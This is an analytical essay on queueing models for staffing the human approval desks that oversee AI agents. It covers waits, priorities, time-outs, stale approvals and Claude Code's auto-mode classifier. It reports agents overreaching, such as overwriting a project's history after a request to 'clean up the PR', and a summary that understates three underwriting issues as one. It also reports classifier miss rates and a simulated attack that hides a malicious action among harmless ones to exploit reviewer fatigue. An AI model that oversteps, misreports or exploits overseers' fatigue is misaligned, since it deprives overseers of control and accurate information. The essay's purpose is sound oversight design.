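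Li and colleagues grouped pull requests by the month they were merged, which can also understate the share of slow ones when a project is growing. Suppose a project receives 100 pull requests in January and 200 in February, and merges half of each month's requests immediately and the other half after one month. In February it merges 100 quick requests from that month and 50 slow ones from January, so only a third of February's merges are slow, although half of all pull requests are.

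Time-outs and automatic closures also distort the measured delays. If a desk denies any request still unanswered after ten minutes, each lapsed request is a delay censored at ten minutes, because no person decided it. Some repositories have a bot that closes pull requests after long inactivity, which can add a cluster of delays of several weeks. Russo avoids the term "decision time" because the records do not show which merges and closures were automatic.

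Automatic merges can shorten or lengthen the measured delay. A script that merges a change as soon as it opens produces a delay of a few seconds with no reviewer involved. If the script waits for a slow test after an approval, the delay includes time after the reviewer has finished. Drafts always lengthen the delay when it is measured from the moment Copilot opens them, because it then includes the agent's own work. It is better to measure from when the author marks the draft as ready for review, which GitHub also records.

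### Which prediction the data can test

The published medians and percentiles combine requests of all ranks and from all hours, so they cannot show whether the longest waits fell on low-ranked requests, as the priority explanation predicts, or on requests that arrived after hours, as the daily-rhythm explanation predicts.

An analyst could use the records behind these figures to test the prediction about daily rhythm. Every pull request has an opening time, and the analyst could estimate a repository's working hours from its maintainers' earlier reviews. The test would compare similar pull requests in the same repository, some opened on a Tuesday morning and others on a Friday evening. It should leave out changes merged by the developer who started the agent, since someone who starts an agent at 22:00 may well be there to merge its work at 22:10. If the Friday pull requests waited until Monday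 regardless of their subject, the likely cause would be that the reviewers were away.

The prediction about priority is much harder to test on pull requests, because GitHub doesn't record how important a maintainer thought a change was before reading it. It does record the size and type of each change, which may influence which one a maintainer opens first. But large changes also take longer to review and correct, and the time from submission to merge includes both that work and the wait before it. Separating the two requires knowing when the reviewer first opened each request. If large changes waited longer to be opened than smaller ones submitted at the same time of day in the same repository, that would be evidence that reviewers put them off.

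Permission prompts would be a better test, since an agent usually stops at them and the tool can time the answer. No published study appears to give the distribution of response times to permission prompts in ordinary work. The closest measurements come from an experiment by Hossain and colleagues, which found median decision times of 16 to 39 seconds, but the volunteers were sitting in front of the prompts and had nothing else to do. Claude Code's traces record how long each tool call waited for permission, so organisations that keep them have much of the necessary data. They would still have to rank the calls, for example by whether the command only reads files or can delete them.

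So far, the direct evidence shows only that delays in the review of pull requests vary far more than a single exponential distribution allows, and that in at least some coding sessions a small share of pauses accounts for most of the time agents wait. Neither finding shows that reviewers chose the important requests first.

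## What a Poisson staffing model predicts and what it leaves out

A manager who knows how many requests arrive and how long reviews take still has to decide how many reviewers to employ. Call centres usually solve the same problem with Erlang C, a formula that the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang developed for telephone exchanges in the 1910s. It assumes Poisson arrivals, exponential review times, and identical reviewers who share one queue.

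### Erlang C for a team of five

Suppose a team of five reviewers receives 60 requests an hour, and each review takes four minutes on average. The load, a, is the arrival rate multiplied by the mean review time: one request a minute × 4 minutes = 4. An average of four reviewers are therefore busy at any moment, so a team of four would have no spare time, while each of the five is busy 80% of the time on average.

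The formula starts from how often the desk holds each number of requests. With k requests under review, reviews finish k times as fast as with one, so k requests are a/k times as likely as k − 1. If an empty desk has a likelihood of 1, the relative likelihoods of one to five requests are 4, 8, 10.7, 10.7 and 8.5. Requests beyond five have to wait, and each additional request multiplies the likelihood by 0.8. The likelihoods from five upwards therefore add up to 8.5/(1 − 0.8) = 42.7, and the total for all numbers of requests is 77.

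A new request has to wait if it finds all five reviewers busy, which happens with probability 42.7/77, or 55%. For c reviewers, the general formula is

P(wait) = A / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(c−1)/(c−1)! + A), with A = (a^c / c!) × c/(c − a)

While all five team members are busy, they finish an average of 1.25 requests a minute and receive an average of one. If they take the oldest request first, the requests that have to wait do so for an exponentially distributed time with a mean of 1/(1.25 − 1) = 4 minutes. The fraction of requests that have to wait is 0.554, so the mean wait over all requests is 0.554 × 4 = 2.2 minutes and the 95th percentile is 4 × ln(0.554/0.05) = 9.6 minutes.

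| Reviewers | Chance of waiting | Mean wait | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | grows without limit | grows without limit |
| 5 | 55% | 2.2 minutes | 9.6 minutes |
| 6 | 28% | 34 seconds | 3.5 minutes |
| 7 | 14% | 11 seconds | 1.3 minutes |

Sharing a queue makes waits much shorter, because a request waits only when all five reviewers are busy. If each reviewer had a separate queue receiving 12 requests an hour, they would be just as busy, but the mean wait would be 16 minutes.

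### Erlang C at the approval gate

Besanson applies this formula to the escalation desk in *SARC* and concludes that the rule for which actions need approval and the number of operators have to be chosen together, because the rule sets the arrival rate. If a lower spending threshold sent the team of five 10% more orders, the mean wait would rise from 2.2 minutes to 4.8. Besanson also suggests telling the agent's planner about the rules, so that it proposes fewer actions that need approval. Halving the original number of requests would cut the mean wait to about 5 seconds, whereas adding a sixth reviewer instead would cut it only to 34 seconds.

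With a ten-minute window, the team of five easily passes Besanson's test, which requires that the mean wait not exceed the time in which an action can still be undone. Yet about 20% of its requests would still be undecided after ten minutes. Adding reviewers makes late decisions rarer but can't eliminate them, so only the automatic denial enforces the limit.

Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, study classifiers that pass a case to a human expert when they do not produce exactly one answer. The paper uses the same queueing model as Besanson, but only to require that the experts' utilisation stay below 1. It adds a cost for delay without calculating the wait. Its lowest-cost method passed on 72% of cases, averaged over 15 data sets. If 100 cases arrived each hour and experts spent four minutes on each of the 72 passed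 to them, five experts would just keep utilisation below 1, but Erlang C gives a mean wait of 17 minutes. A sixth expert would cut the wait to 1.7 minutes. If experts are scarce, the method can instead be set to allow more errors and pass on fewer cases.

The review time in the formula is also partly a management decision. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (Xiao, 2026) models physicians who can confirm an AI's diagnosis in five minutes or make their own in ten. In the main example, 50 patients arrive an hour, and the cheapest arrangement has five physicians confirming the AI's diagnoses, with a mean wait of 3.7 minutes under Erlang C. But if physicians had to bear more than 60% of the cost of an error, they would prefer to make their own diagnoses, and at least nine would be needed for the same number of patients. The numbers are illustrative, but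 review time would also depend on liability at an approval desk that held reviewers responsible for what they approve.

Coarser models leave out delays within a day. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) simulates a software team one sprint, or fixed work period, at a time. The number of questions from agents in each sprint is a Poisson count whose mean grows with the agents' output and with the accumulated flaws in the code, so forty questions in one afternoon have the same effect as forty spread over the sprint. *Operating Imperfect AI* follows the queue continuously and applies a penalty that rises ever faster as the queue grows, but it still assumes exponentially distributed review times.

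### The example desk put together

The earlier sections changed the example desk's assumptions one at a time, and the table combines those changes. Every row has one reviewer, 24 requests an hour and a mean review time of two minutes, so a Poisson staffing model predicts the first row's figures for all of them. "Mixed reviews" are the one-minute prompts and occasional 38-minute pull requests from the previous section, whose review times have a squared coefficient of variation of 9.

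| The example desk with | Mean wait | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson arrivals and exponential reviews | 8 minutes | 28 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Highest priority first | 8 minutes | 35 minutes | about 100 minutes |
| An hour's absence whenever the queue is empty | 38 minutes | 70 minutes | 86 minutes |
| Mixed reviews | 40 minutes | 143 minutes | 226 minutes |
| Batches of ten | 53 minutes | 156 minutes | 240 minutes |
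| Batches of ten and mixed reviews | 85 minutes | about 4.5 hours | about 7 hours |
| Batches, mixed reviews and absences | 115 minutes | about 5 hours | about 7.6 hours |

The 85 minutes come from the batch formula. Ten reviews take 20 minutes on average, and their total has a variance of 10 × 9 × 2² = 360, so the mean square is 400 + 360 = 760. A batch then waits

0.04 × 760 / (2 × 0.2) = 76 minutes

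before the reviewer starts on it, and the requests ahead of a given one in the same batch add 9 minutes on average. Absences of exactly an hour add another 30 minutes, for a total of 115. These are long-run averages, and with waits this long the desk would not settle into them within one working day.

The mean wait is the sum of the separate effects, which is 8 minutes plus 45 for batches, 32 for mixed reviews and 30 for absences. This sum holds only at a fixed utilisation, because the delays from batches and mixed reviews grow as the desk gets busier, while the delay from absences stays at 30 minutes.

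| Requests an hour | Utilisation | Poisson model | Batches, mixed reviews and absences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.5 | 2 minutes | 58 minutes |
| 24 | 0.8 | 8 minutes | 115 minutes |
| 27 | 0.9 | 18 minutes | 210 minutes |

Adding three requests an hour lengthens the mean wait by 10 minutes in the Poisson model and by 95 minutes at the combined desk. A manager who used the model to judge whether the desk could take on another agent would underestimate the added delay by a factor of almost ten.

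Even at a fixed load, prioritizing requests changes how much the other effects add to each wait. If the reviewer takes the oldest request first, hourly absences add 30 minutes to every request's mean wait. If the reviewer takes the most important first, they add 6 minutes for the highest-ranked request and 150 for the lowest-ranked. The lowest-ranked request is delayed longer because higher-ranked ones pile up during the absence and keep arriving while the reviewer clears them. At the desk with batches, mixed reviews and absences, the highest-ranked request would wait 14 minutes on average and the lowest-ranked more than ten hours, although the mean over all requests would still be 115 minutes.

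### A wrong mean and a wrong tail

The model predicts the wrong mean wait when requests arrive in batches, when reviews are of different kinds or when reviewers are absent. A manager could discover that error by averaging the waits in a log. Averaging would not reveal the error that priorities cause, because the model still predicts the right mean and only the percentiles are wrong.

Correcting the mean often repairs most of the tail as well. At a busy desk that takes the oldest request first, waits are approximately exponential even if the arrivals and reviews are not, as long as both have a finite variance and bursts are short compared with the waits. The baseline formula then becomes

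P(wait > t) ≈ ρ · e^(−ρt/W)

where W is the corrected mean. For mixed reviews, with W = 40 minutes, this gives a 99th percentile of 219 minutes, close to the true 226. For batches and mixed reviews together, it gives 7.8 hours instead of 7.

Correcting the mean does not fix the formula for the other two changes. For hourly absences, the corrected mean gives a 99th percentile of 208 minutes instead of the true 86, because an absence can never add more than an hour. For priorities, the mean needs no correction, so the formula still gives 44 minutes instead of about 100. To predict how long the slowest requests take, a manager therefore needs to know the order of review and the reviewer's hours, as well as the mean.

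### Kingman's approximation

The standard correction for irregular arrivals and reviews is Kingman's approximation, which *Queue & AI* recommends for bursty arrivals. It puts the squared coefficient of variation of the gaps between arrivals, c_a², next to that of the review times, c_s²:

W ≈ ρ/(1 − ρ) × (c_a² + c_s²)/2 × m

The formula is exact for Poisson arrivals, where c_a² is 1. At the example desk, it gives 4 × (c_a² + c_s²) minutes. If requests arrived exactly every two and a half minutes, c_a² would be 0 and the formula would give 4 minutes, while the true value is 3.4.

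The approximation is less reliable for the bursts that agents produce, because c_a² doesn't depend on the order of the gaps between requests. A common remedy is to replace c_a² with the index of dispersion over long windows. The table shows results with both measures for the arrival patterns from the section on agents' requests, assuming exponentially distributed review times.

| Arrivals | True mean wait | Kingman, from the gaps | Kingman, from the index of dispersion |
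|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 8 minutes | 8 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Batches of exactly ten | 53 minutes | 80 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Batches of random size, ten on average | 98 minutes | 80 minutes | 80 minutes |
| Busy and quiet spells of two hours on average | 43 minutes | about 10 minutes | 56 minutes |

A manager who looked only at the gaps would miss the busy spells almost entirely. The index of dispersion is off by at most about a third here, which is probably good enough for deciding whether a desk needs help. But measuring it requires a log that covers many busy spells.

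For a team, the usual shortcut is to multiply the Erlang C wait by the same factor, (c_a² + c_s²)/2. With Poisson arrivals and mixed reviews, this raises the five reviewers' mean wait from 2.2 minutes to 11. The shortcut is rough for large teams, where one long review takes up only a small part of capacity.

### Square-root staffing and peakedness

Large teams have a simpler rule. If every request found a free reviewer at once, the number of reviews in progress would follow a Poisson distribution whose mean is the load R, and its standard deviation would be √R. The square-root rule employs enough people for the average load plus a safety margin of β standard deviations:

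reviewers = R + β√R

A larger β makes waiting rarer. For a load of 16, such as 240 requests an hour at four minutes each, β = 1 gives 16 + 4 = 20 reviewers. They are busy 80% of the time, like the team of five, but requests wait only 15 seconds on average.

A real team of 20 is short of reviewers more often than this reasoning suggests, because requests that have to wait stay at the desk longer. The chance of needing more than 20 reviewers is 16% under the normal approximation to the Poisson distribution, while the chance of waiting is 26% under Erlang C. *Staffing for many-server systems facing non-standard arrival processes* (2020) acknowledges this gap but reports that square-root rules have still given accurate results.

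Bursts call for a larger margin. Hong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Staffing under Taylor's Law*, write the rule in terms of the variance, which need not equal the mean. The ratio of variance to mean for the number of reviews in progress, again with unlimited reviewers, is called the peakedness, z. The rule becomes

reviewers = R + β√(zR)

Suppose requests arrive in batches of ten and review times are exponential. When one request is under review, on average half of the nine others from its batch are too, so z = 1 + 9/2 = 5.5. A load of 16 then needs 16 + √(5.5 × 16) = 25.4 reviewers, which rounds up to 26. With 20 reviewers, the margin would be 0.43 standard deviations instead of one.

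Less variable review times would increase the peakedness. If every review took exactly four minutes, all ten requests in a batch would be under review at the same time. The peakedness would be 10, and the rule would give 29 reviewers. With a single reviewer, constant review times shorten the wait, so a correction that works for one reviewer can shift the estimate in the wrong direction for a large team.

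Batches also make it less clear what a short wait means. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) studies remote operators who help driverless cars. In one arrangement, a car that is unsure what to do sends the control centre many simulated versions of the next few moments, and a different operator can choose a path for each, so one car creates a whole batch of tasks. The paper distinguishes between starting at least one task immediately and starting all of them. These are the same for single requests but can need very different numbers of staff for batches. With 26 reviewers and a load of 16, ten reviewers are free on average, so a batch of ten can start in full only a little more than half the time. Giving whole batches the same margin would take about 36 reviewers.

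A normal approximation may be poor here, as Daw and colleagues warn for systems where arrivals are infrequent. With batches of ten, a load of 16 corresponds to fewer than two full batches in progress, so the number of busy reviewers moves in large jumps. Their method treats the work like water in a reservoir, which rises suddenly when a batch arrives and then drains. It implies that staffing should grow in proportion to batch size when batches are large.

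### Arrival rates that change or are unknown

All these formulas assume a known, constant average arrival rate. Call centres provide the best evidence on how well that assumption holds. *Statistical Analysis of a Telephone Call Center* (Brown, Gans and colleagues, 2005) examined a year of calls to an Israeli bank, including about 450,000 from customers who asked to speak to a person.

They divided the day into blocks as short as six minutes and tested whether calls within each block arrived as a Poisson process at a constant rate. The test detected no deviation in samples of a few hundred calls, and only a very small one with more than 48,000 calls. Kim and Whitt (2014), in *Are Call Center and Hospital Arrivals Well Modeled by Nonhomogeneous Poisson Processes?*, applied similar tests to a bank's call centre and a hospital emergency department. According to *Can Customer Arrival Rates Be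 Modelled by Sine Waves?*, both studies found real arrivals consistent with a Poisson process whose rate varies over time.

The call-centre results support the Poisson assumption only for desks that serve many unrelated agents, because people mostly phone a bank independently of one another.

The bank's arrival rate was much harder to predict than the Poisson result might suggest. Brown and colleagues rejected a model in which the rate depended only on the time of day, the day of the week and the type of customer. Even when they used the previous day's volume, their 15-minute forecasts were typically off by 16% of the rate at midday and 25% early and late in the day.

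An unpredictable arrival rate lengthens waits even if arrivals are Poisson at any given moment. Suppose the example desk always has a reviewer on duty and receives 20 requests an hour in half of the weeks and 28 in the others. The mean wait is 4 minutes in the quiet weeks and 28 minutes in the busy ones, or about 18 minutes over all requests. A Poisson model based on the average of 24 requests an hour would predict 8 minutes. It underestimates the wait because the queue grows more in a busy week than it shrinks in a quiet one.

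Uncertainty about the rate matters most for large teams. If the load averages R with a standard deviation of 20% of R, the number of reviews in progress has a variance of R + (0.2R)². The first term is ordinary Poisson variation, and the second grows with the square of the load. The table applies the staffing rule with β = 1.

| Arrivals | Reviewers for a load of 16 | Reviewers for a load of 160 |
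|---|---|---|
| Poisson, known rate | 20 | 173 |
| Poisson, rate uncertain by 20% | 22 | 195 |
| Batches of ten, known rate | 26 | 190 |

Batches are the larger problem at the small desk. At the large desk, many batches overlap and partly even out, but a day that is 20% busier than expected affects every reviewer.

Real call volumes may lie between these cases. Hong and colleagues analysed ten-minute counts of calls to New York City's 311 information line on 96 weekdays in 2017. The variance of the counts grew as the mean to the power 1.21, whereas under a Poisson process it would grow in proportion to the mean. They derive a safety margin proportional to R^0.605, so a tenfold load needs about four times the margin. It would need 3.2 times the margin under Poisson arrivals and ten times if the uncertainty were a fixed percentage of the rate. But the estimate comes from comparing busy and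 quiet times of day at one call centre, so a growing approval desk may follow a different pattern.

Regular daily peaks are easier to plan for than unpredictable days. Managers commonly divide the day into half-hours and apply Erlang C to each with its own arrival rate. This accounts for changes in the average but not for extra variation around it, because the model still assumes that the counts in each half-hour have a variance equal to their mean. It also ignores any queue left over from the previous half-hour. If the example desk received 36 requests an hour for two hours and then 12 an hour, the reviewer would start the quiet period with a backlog of about 12 requests and need about 40 minutes to clear it. A separate calculation for the quiet period would give a mean wait of 80 seconds.

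The bank's records also show why an average service time can mislead. Service times were close to lognormal and varied enough to make the mean wait 1.26 times the prediction for exponential service times. In the first ten months of the year, 7% of calls lasted less than ten seconds, mostly because staff were hanging up on customers to get extra rest. After the manager intervened, the share fell to 2%. In a staffing model, those calls would have counted as very efficient service, as would an approval given without reading.

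### When the simple model is good enough

A Poisson model is adequate for a desk that serves many unrelated agents, each making infrequent requests one at a time. A reviewer must always be on duty and take the oldest request first. The model also needs a reliable estimate of the arrival rate, and review times must vary no more than exponentially distributed ones.

Small departures from the model's assumptions matter little if the desk has spare capacity. At a utilisation of 0.5, an index of dispersion of 1.5 and a squared coefficient of variation of 1.5 together raise the example desk's mean wait from 2 minutes to 3.5. At 0.9, they raise it from 18 minutes to 27.5. The relative error is larger at the lower utilisation, but an extra 90 seconds will rarely change how many reviewers an organisation needs.

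The model overestimates delay when something limits the queue's growth, such as agents pausing until each decision is made or reviewers working faster when the queue is long. It also overestimates delay when requests are evenly spaced. If ten scheduled jobs request approval six minutes apart and every review takes two minutes, none has to wait, but a Poisson model predicts a mean wait of one minute.

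Requests that lapse can also shorten the queue, as callers do when they hang up. Erlang A, a variant of Erlang C, allows for this by giving each caller a random, exponentially distributed limit on how long they will wait. At the Israeli bank, where about a fifth of callers gave up, Erlang A predicted slightly longer waits than the real ones in moderately and heavily loaded hours. Brown and colleagues recommended using it as an upper bound.

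That bound no longer holds if those who give up come back. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) examines call centres for SNAP, the United States' food assistance programme, where people who hang up may still need an interview to keep their benefits and so call again. Erlang A assumes they are gone for good, and the paper finds that the model can recommend up to 84% fewer staff than are needed when repeat calls are included. An approval desk with a time limit could have the same problem. If a request lapses after ten minutes and its agent, or the person who runs it, submits it again, the lapse doesn't save the reviewer any work, and a log that counts each attempt separately will record one long wait as several short ones.

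## What shortens the longest waits

At the desk with batches, mixed reviews and hourly absences, each of the three lengthens the wait and needs its own remedy. Staggering the agents' schedules does not help a request that arrives after the reviewer has left, and a longer rota does little when forty requests arrive at once. Low-ranked requests need another remedy, because priorities lengthen their waits without changing the mean.

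### Fewer requests at once

Limiting how many agents run at the same time also limits how many requests can pile up, provided each agent stops until it gets a decision. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend limiting how many sub-agents run at once. They are mainly concerned about sub-agents that keep running after the agent that launched them has stopped, but the same limit would shorten an approval queue.

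In the closed loop where agents run for ten minutes between two-minute reviews, 20 agents wait an average of 30 minutes for a decision. Limiting the loop to ten agents cuts the wait to 10.4 minutes and only lowers the reviewer's output from 30 decisions an hour to 29.4. A limit of six cuts the wait to 4.8 minutes, but the reviewer makes only 24.2 decisions an hour. Tasks beyond the limit have to wait to start, which is often better than waiting partway through, because they have no half-finished work to go out of date.

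Staggering scheduled jobs takes almost no effort. If ten hourly jobs all request approval on the hour and each review takes two minutes, the jobs wait nine minutes on average, and spacing them out removes the wait. Staggering can't spread out requests caused by faults, because faults don't follow a schedule.

Grouping related requests into one decision shortens waits only if it reduces the reviewer's reading. Suppose the reviewer who receives requests in batches of ten decides each batch as a whole. If this takes as long as ten separate reviews, every request waits until the whole batch is finished, and the mean oversight delay rises from 55 minutes to 64. If reading the shared background once halves the work, the delay falls to about 14 minutes, because the reviewer is then busy only 40% of the time.

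When reviewers approve requests as a group, they can miss an action that should be rejected. In *ZeroGate*, a design for checking approved actions just before they run, Wang (2026) suggests that reviewers could inspect related requests together but should record a separate outcome for each. Wang did not test this with reviewers.

A standing approval also covers future requests. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends limiting each one to a specific command, parameter or resource. In practice, people write much broader rules. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had created a rule that allows some shell commands to run without asking. Many of these rules allowed any Python or Node command, which in effect allows everything.

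### A guarantee for low-ranked requests

If a request's priority rises while it waits, newer requests can overtake it only for a limited time. Suppose the example desk gives each request a head start based on its rank, from 30 minutes for the highest to none for the lowest, and the reviewer always takes the request with the largest sum of head start and time waited. A lowest-ranked request that arrives at 10:00 can then be overtaken only by requests that arrive before 10:30, and on average at most six of those rank high enough. They add at most 12 minutes, on average, to the 8 minutes of work already at the desk when a request arrives. The lowest-ranked request therefore waits at most 20 minutes on average, compared with 40 under fixed priorities. The mean wait over all requests is still 8 minutes, so the more important ones wait longer than they would under fixed priorities.

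Ageing does not always remove the heavy tail. In one of the models in *Human activity modeling and Barabasi's queueing systems*, the tail returns when tasks arrive almost as fast as the server can handle them. Jo, Pan and Kaski (2011), in *Time-Varying Priority Queuing Models for Human Dynamics*, found power-law tails even for a task whose priority grows as a power of time. A desk is safer with a rule like the one above, which sets a definite age at which a request outranks every newcomer.

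The alternative is to reserve some of the reviewer's time for requests regardless of priority. The occasional random choices in Barabási's model have this effect, but a fixed rule is more predictable. If every fifth review goes to the oldest request, one that arrives behind four others gets its turn by the 25th review, or within about 50 minutes if each review takes the average two minutes. An urgent request sometimes waits two minutes longer as a result.

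Wang lists ageing and reserving capacity for older cases as candidates, "not demonstrated guarantees". Queueing theory supports both reasonably well, but no published trial has tested either at an approval desk.

### Covering the gaps

The wait grows with the square of the length of a reviewer's absence, so a rota should break up the longest gap first. The figures in the table apply when agents make requests around the clock and reviewers clear them quickly when present.

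| Who is there | Longest absence | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, 9:00 to 17:00 on weekdays | 64 hours | 15.2 hours |
| A second weekday shift, 17:00 to 1:00 | 56 hours | 10.1 hours |
| One weekday reviewer, and a brief check at 13:00 on Saturday and Sunday | 24 hours | 7.1 hours |
| Three weekday shifts, from Monday 9:00 to Saturday 9:00 | 48 hours | 6.9 hours |

Two short weekend checks reduce the mean wait more than adding 40 hours of weekday cover does, and almost as much as adding 80, though they take up part of somebody's weekend.

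During the day, reviewers also need to check for requests at different times. At a quiet desk with one reviewer who checks every hour, requests wait 30 minutes on average. Adding a second reviewer who checks half an hour after the first reduces the average to 15 minutes. If the two choose their hourly times independently, it is 20 minutes.

A shared rota replaces someone who knows the agent's task with someone who may not, so reviews could take longer. AWS recommends a compromise in which the software contacts a second reviewer only if the first does not answer in time.

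### Separating long reviews from short ones

The table shows four ways to handle reviews at the desk that gets both one-minute prompts and occasional 38-minute pull requests. It doesn't include the time a reviewer needs to get back into an interrupted review.

| Arrangement | Mean wait for prompts | Mean oversight delay for pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, in order of arrival | 40 minutes | 78 minutes |
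| One reviewer, prompts first, no interruptions | 13 minutes | 104 minutes |
| One reviewer, who interrupts pull requests for prompts | 19 seconds | 128 minutes |
| A second reviewer for pull requests | 19 seconds | 51 minutes |

With one reviewer, waits become much shorter for prompts but longer for pull requests. Adding a second reviewer shortens waits for both, but each reviewer is then busy only about 40% of the time.

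Better evidence can shorten reviews. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, a summary of an agent's steps took less time to judge than the full log. AWS recommends storing the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the possible consequences before notifying the reviewer, and highlighting the key points. A command alone can be almost useless as evidence. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* points out that approving the harmless-looking `python3 setup.py` authorises whatever code the script contains.

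A summary can also mislead. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) describes an insurance agent that finds three departures from the underwriting guidelines but reports "one material issue". An underwriter who reads only the summary approves the policy. The paper's design records the three findings as facts and stores the summary separately, as a claim about them.

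### Time-outs

A time-out limits the longest wait, whatever its cause. Suppose a request at the example desk lapses, and counts as refused, if the reviewer hasn't started it within ten minutes. About 8% of requests then lapse, or 15 in an eight-hour day, and the rest wait 3 minutes on average. Without the time-out, 29% would wait longer than ten minutes. The share that lapses is much smaller than that because each lapsed request saves the reviewer two minutes, unless somebody submits it again.

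Time limits cause work to be lost. If the reviewer goes home at 17:00, nearly every request that arrives overnight will exceed a ten-minute limit and be refused. In Apache Airflow, a review has no time limit unless the developer sets one, and the limit covers all rounds together, including the time the agent spends on revisions. By default the reviewer can see five versions, and a request for changes to the fifth makes the task fail. A retry repeats all the agent's work, including its tool calls, unless the developer has chosen to save the agent's progress.

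According to its *exec approvals* documentation, the agent framework OpenClaw by default blocks a command that needs approval if no approval screen is reachable. It can also be set to allow the command only if it is on a list of permitted commands, or to allow it regardless.

Approving requests by default when they expire also limits the delay, but then no one checks the requests that have waited longest. If a fault sends 40 requests to the example desk at once, the reviewer can start about five of them in the first ten minutes, and the rest would go ahead unread. Wang insists that an expired request must never count as approved. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), agent frameworks are converging on a similar principle, that an agent resumes only after an explicit, recorded decision.

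### When the approval comes too late

A long wait can also make the decision wrong. Bhadane and colleagues give the example of an insurance claim for $4,800, which an agent may approve without senior review because it is below $5,000. Before the payment goes out, a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200, so the approval no longer covers the claim. They propose recording the facts behind each approval and rechecking them just before the action. In a scripted replay of 42 cases, this method identified 15 approvals that later changes had invalidated and stopped 14 of the actions in time. The comparison system never rechecked anything, so the replay shows only how the design works.

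*Right to History* (2026) proposes a similar check for actions awaiting human approval. After a person approves an action, the software runs all its checks on it again, since the agent's permissions may have changed during the wait.

Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, measured how often approvals expire in five simulated systems, including a sensor network and a job dispatcher. Of the approvals that were correct when given, between 3.4% and 24.7% were wrong eight simulation steps later. Their method estimates how long each approval will last:

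steps an approval stays valid ≈ distance from the limit / recent change per step

Suppose a network is allowed to lose up to 10% of its data packets and now loses 6%. If that figure has recently moved by about one percentage point per step, an approval is estimated to stay valid for four steps, though a sudden jump in losses can make this estimate wrong. Rejecting approvals older than their estimated lifetime cut the share that had become wrong to between 0 and 1.8%, but such a rule may also reject some that are still valid.

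These approvals were automatic, and a simulation step has no fixed length in minutes, but one result is still relevant to human reviewers. In two of the five systems, the correct verdict on nearly half of all proposed actions had changed after a single step, and the share hardly rose after that. In systems like these, moderately faster approval would help little, and only a fresh check just before the action would make a real difference.

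### What automated review leaves for people

A classifier that decides requests in a person's place changes the flow of requests to human approvers. In Claude Code's auto mode, most actions don't reach the classifier, because read-only tools, actions that the user's rules allow, and edits to files inside the project go ahead without it. The classifier checks the rest with a quick filter that tends to block, then reasons more slowly about whatever the filter has flagged.

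Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

If every blocked action went to a person, 10,000 harmless actions a day would produce 850 requests with the filter alone and 40 with both stages. The example desk can review 240 requests in an eight-hour day, so the second stage would make the queue manageable, but it more than doubles the share of overreaching actions that get through. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore treats reviewer capacity as a factor in choosing a filter's settings.

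In auto mode, most blocked actions don't go to a person either. The agent receives the reason for the block and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, or ends the run if no user is present. A few actions, such as deleting critical directories, still need a person's approval in every mode, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

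In the Anthropic article *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. If the example desk received a ninth of its requests and they still took two minutes each, the mean wait would fall from 8 minutes to 12 seconds. But if the remaining requests averaged ten minutes each, the mean wait would be 8 minutes again.

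The remaining requests are probably harder and may also be more clustered. This is an inference from the fallback rules, not a measurement. If the classifier blocked harmless actions independently at a rate of 0.4%, the chance of three blocks in a row would be one in 16 million, and 20 blocks would take 5,000 actions on average. A session that falls back to manual approval has therefore probably run into a persistent problem, either because the agent keeps trying something risky or because the classifier keeps misjudging the same kind of action. A person then has to approve that session's actions one after another. If many agents run into the same obstacle, such as a new access rule, several sessions could fall back at the same time.

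In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. In one case, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's history, which the user hadn't mentioned. Anthropic's caution about high-stakes infrastructure therefore still applies, and Vorwerck describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who checks each action by hand when working on live systems. Requests from such work take a long time to review, and it is dangerous to rush them.

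### Limits on the load

Several proposals from 2026 would make reviewing capacity an explicit limit. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer, by risk level and time period. Above that load, the organisation should slow the agents down, pause the low-priority ones or add reviewers. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a similar limit on how often an agent may ask for approval. It also suggests responding to a surge in requests by narrowing what the agent may do or by requiring a second approver. Narrowing the agent's scope reduces the work, but requiring a second approver adds to it when reviewers have the least time.

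Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated what such a limit might achieve, using 125 coding-agent actions, most of which needed approval or blocking. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes until the number of requests exceeds a set capacity. Each further request then lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 50 requests, sending every action to the reviewer let 39% of the dangerous ones through, while sending only 72% of the actions let 22% through. An attacker could exploit this fatigue by hiding one malicious action among 50 harmless ones. This worked 40% of the time when the gate sent the reviewer 88% of routine actions. Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it, so the simulation does not show where a real reviewer's limit lies.

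Reid and colleagues also recommend tracking how long requests have been waiting. The age of the oldest request is a better basis for an alarm than the number waiting, because one neglected request hardly changes the length of the queue. At the example desk, an alarm set at 44 minutes would go off for about two requests a day even under ideal conditions. A desk with a time-out also has to count lapsed requests, since no request can wait longer than the limit.

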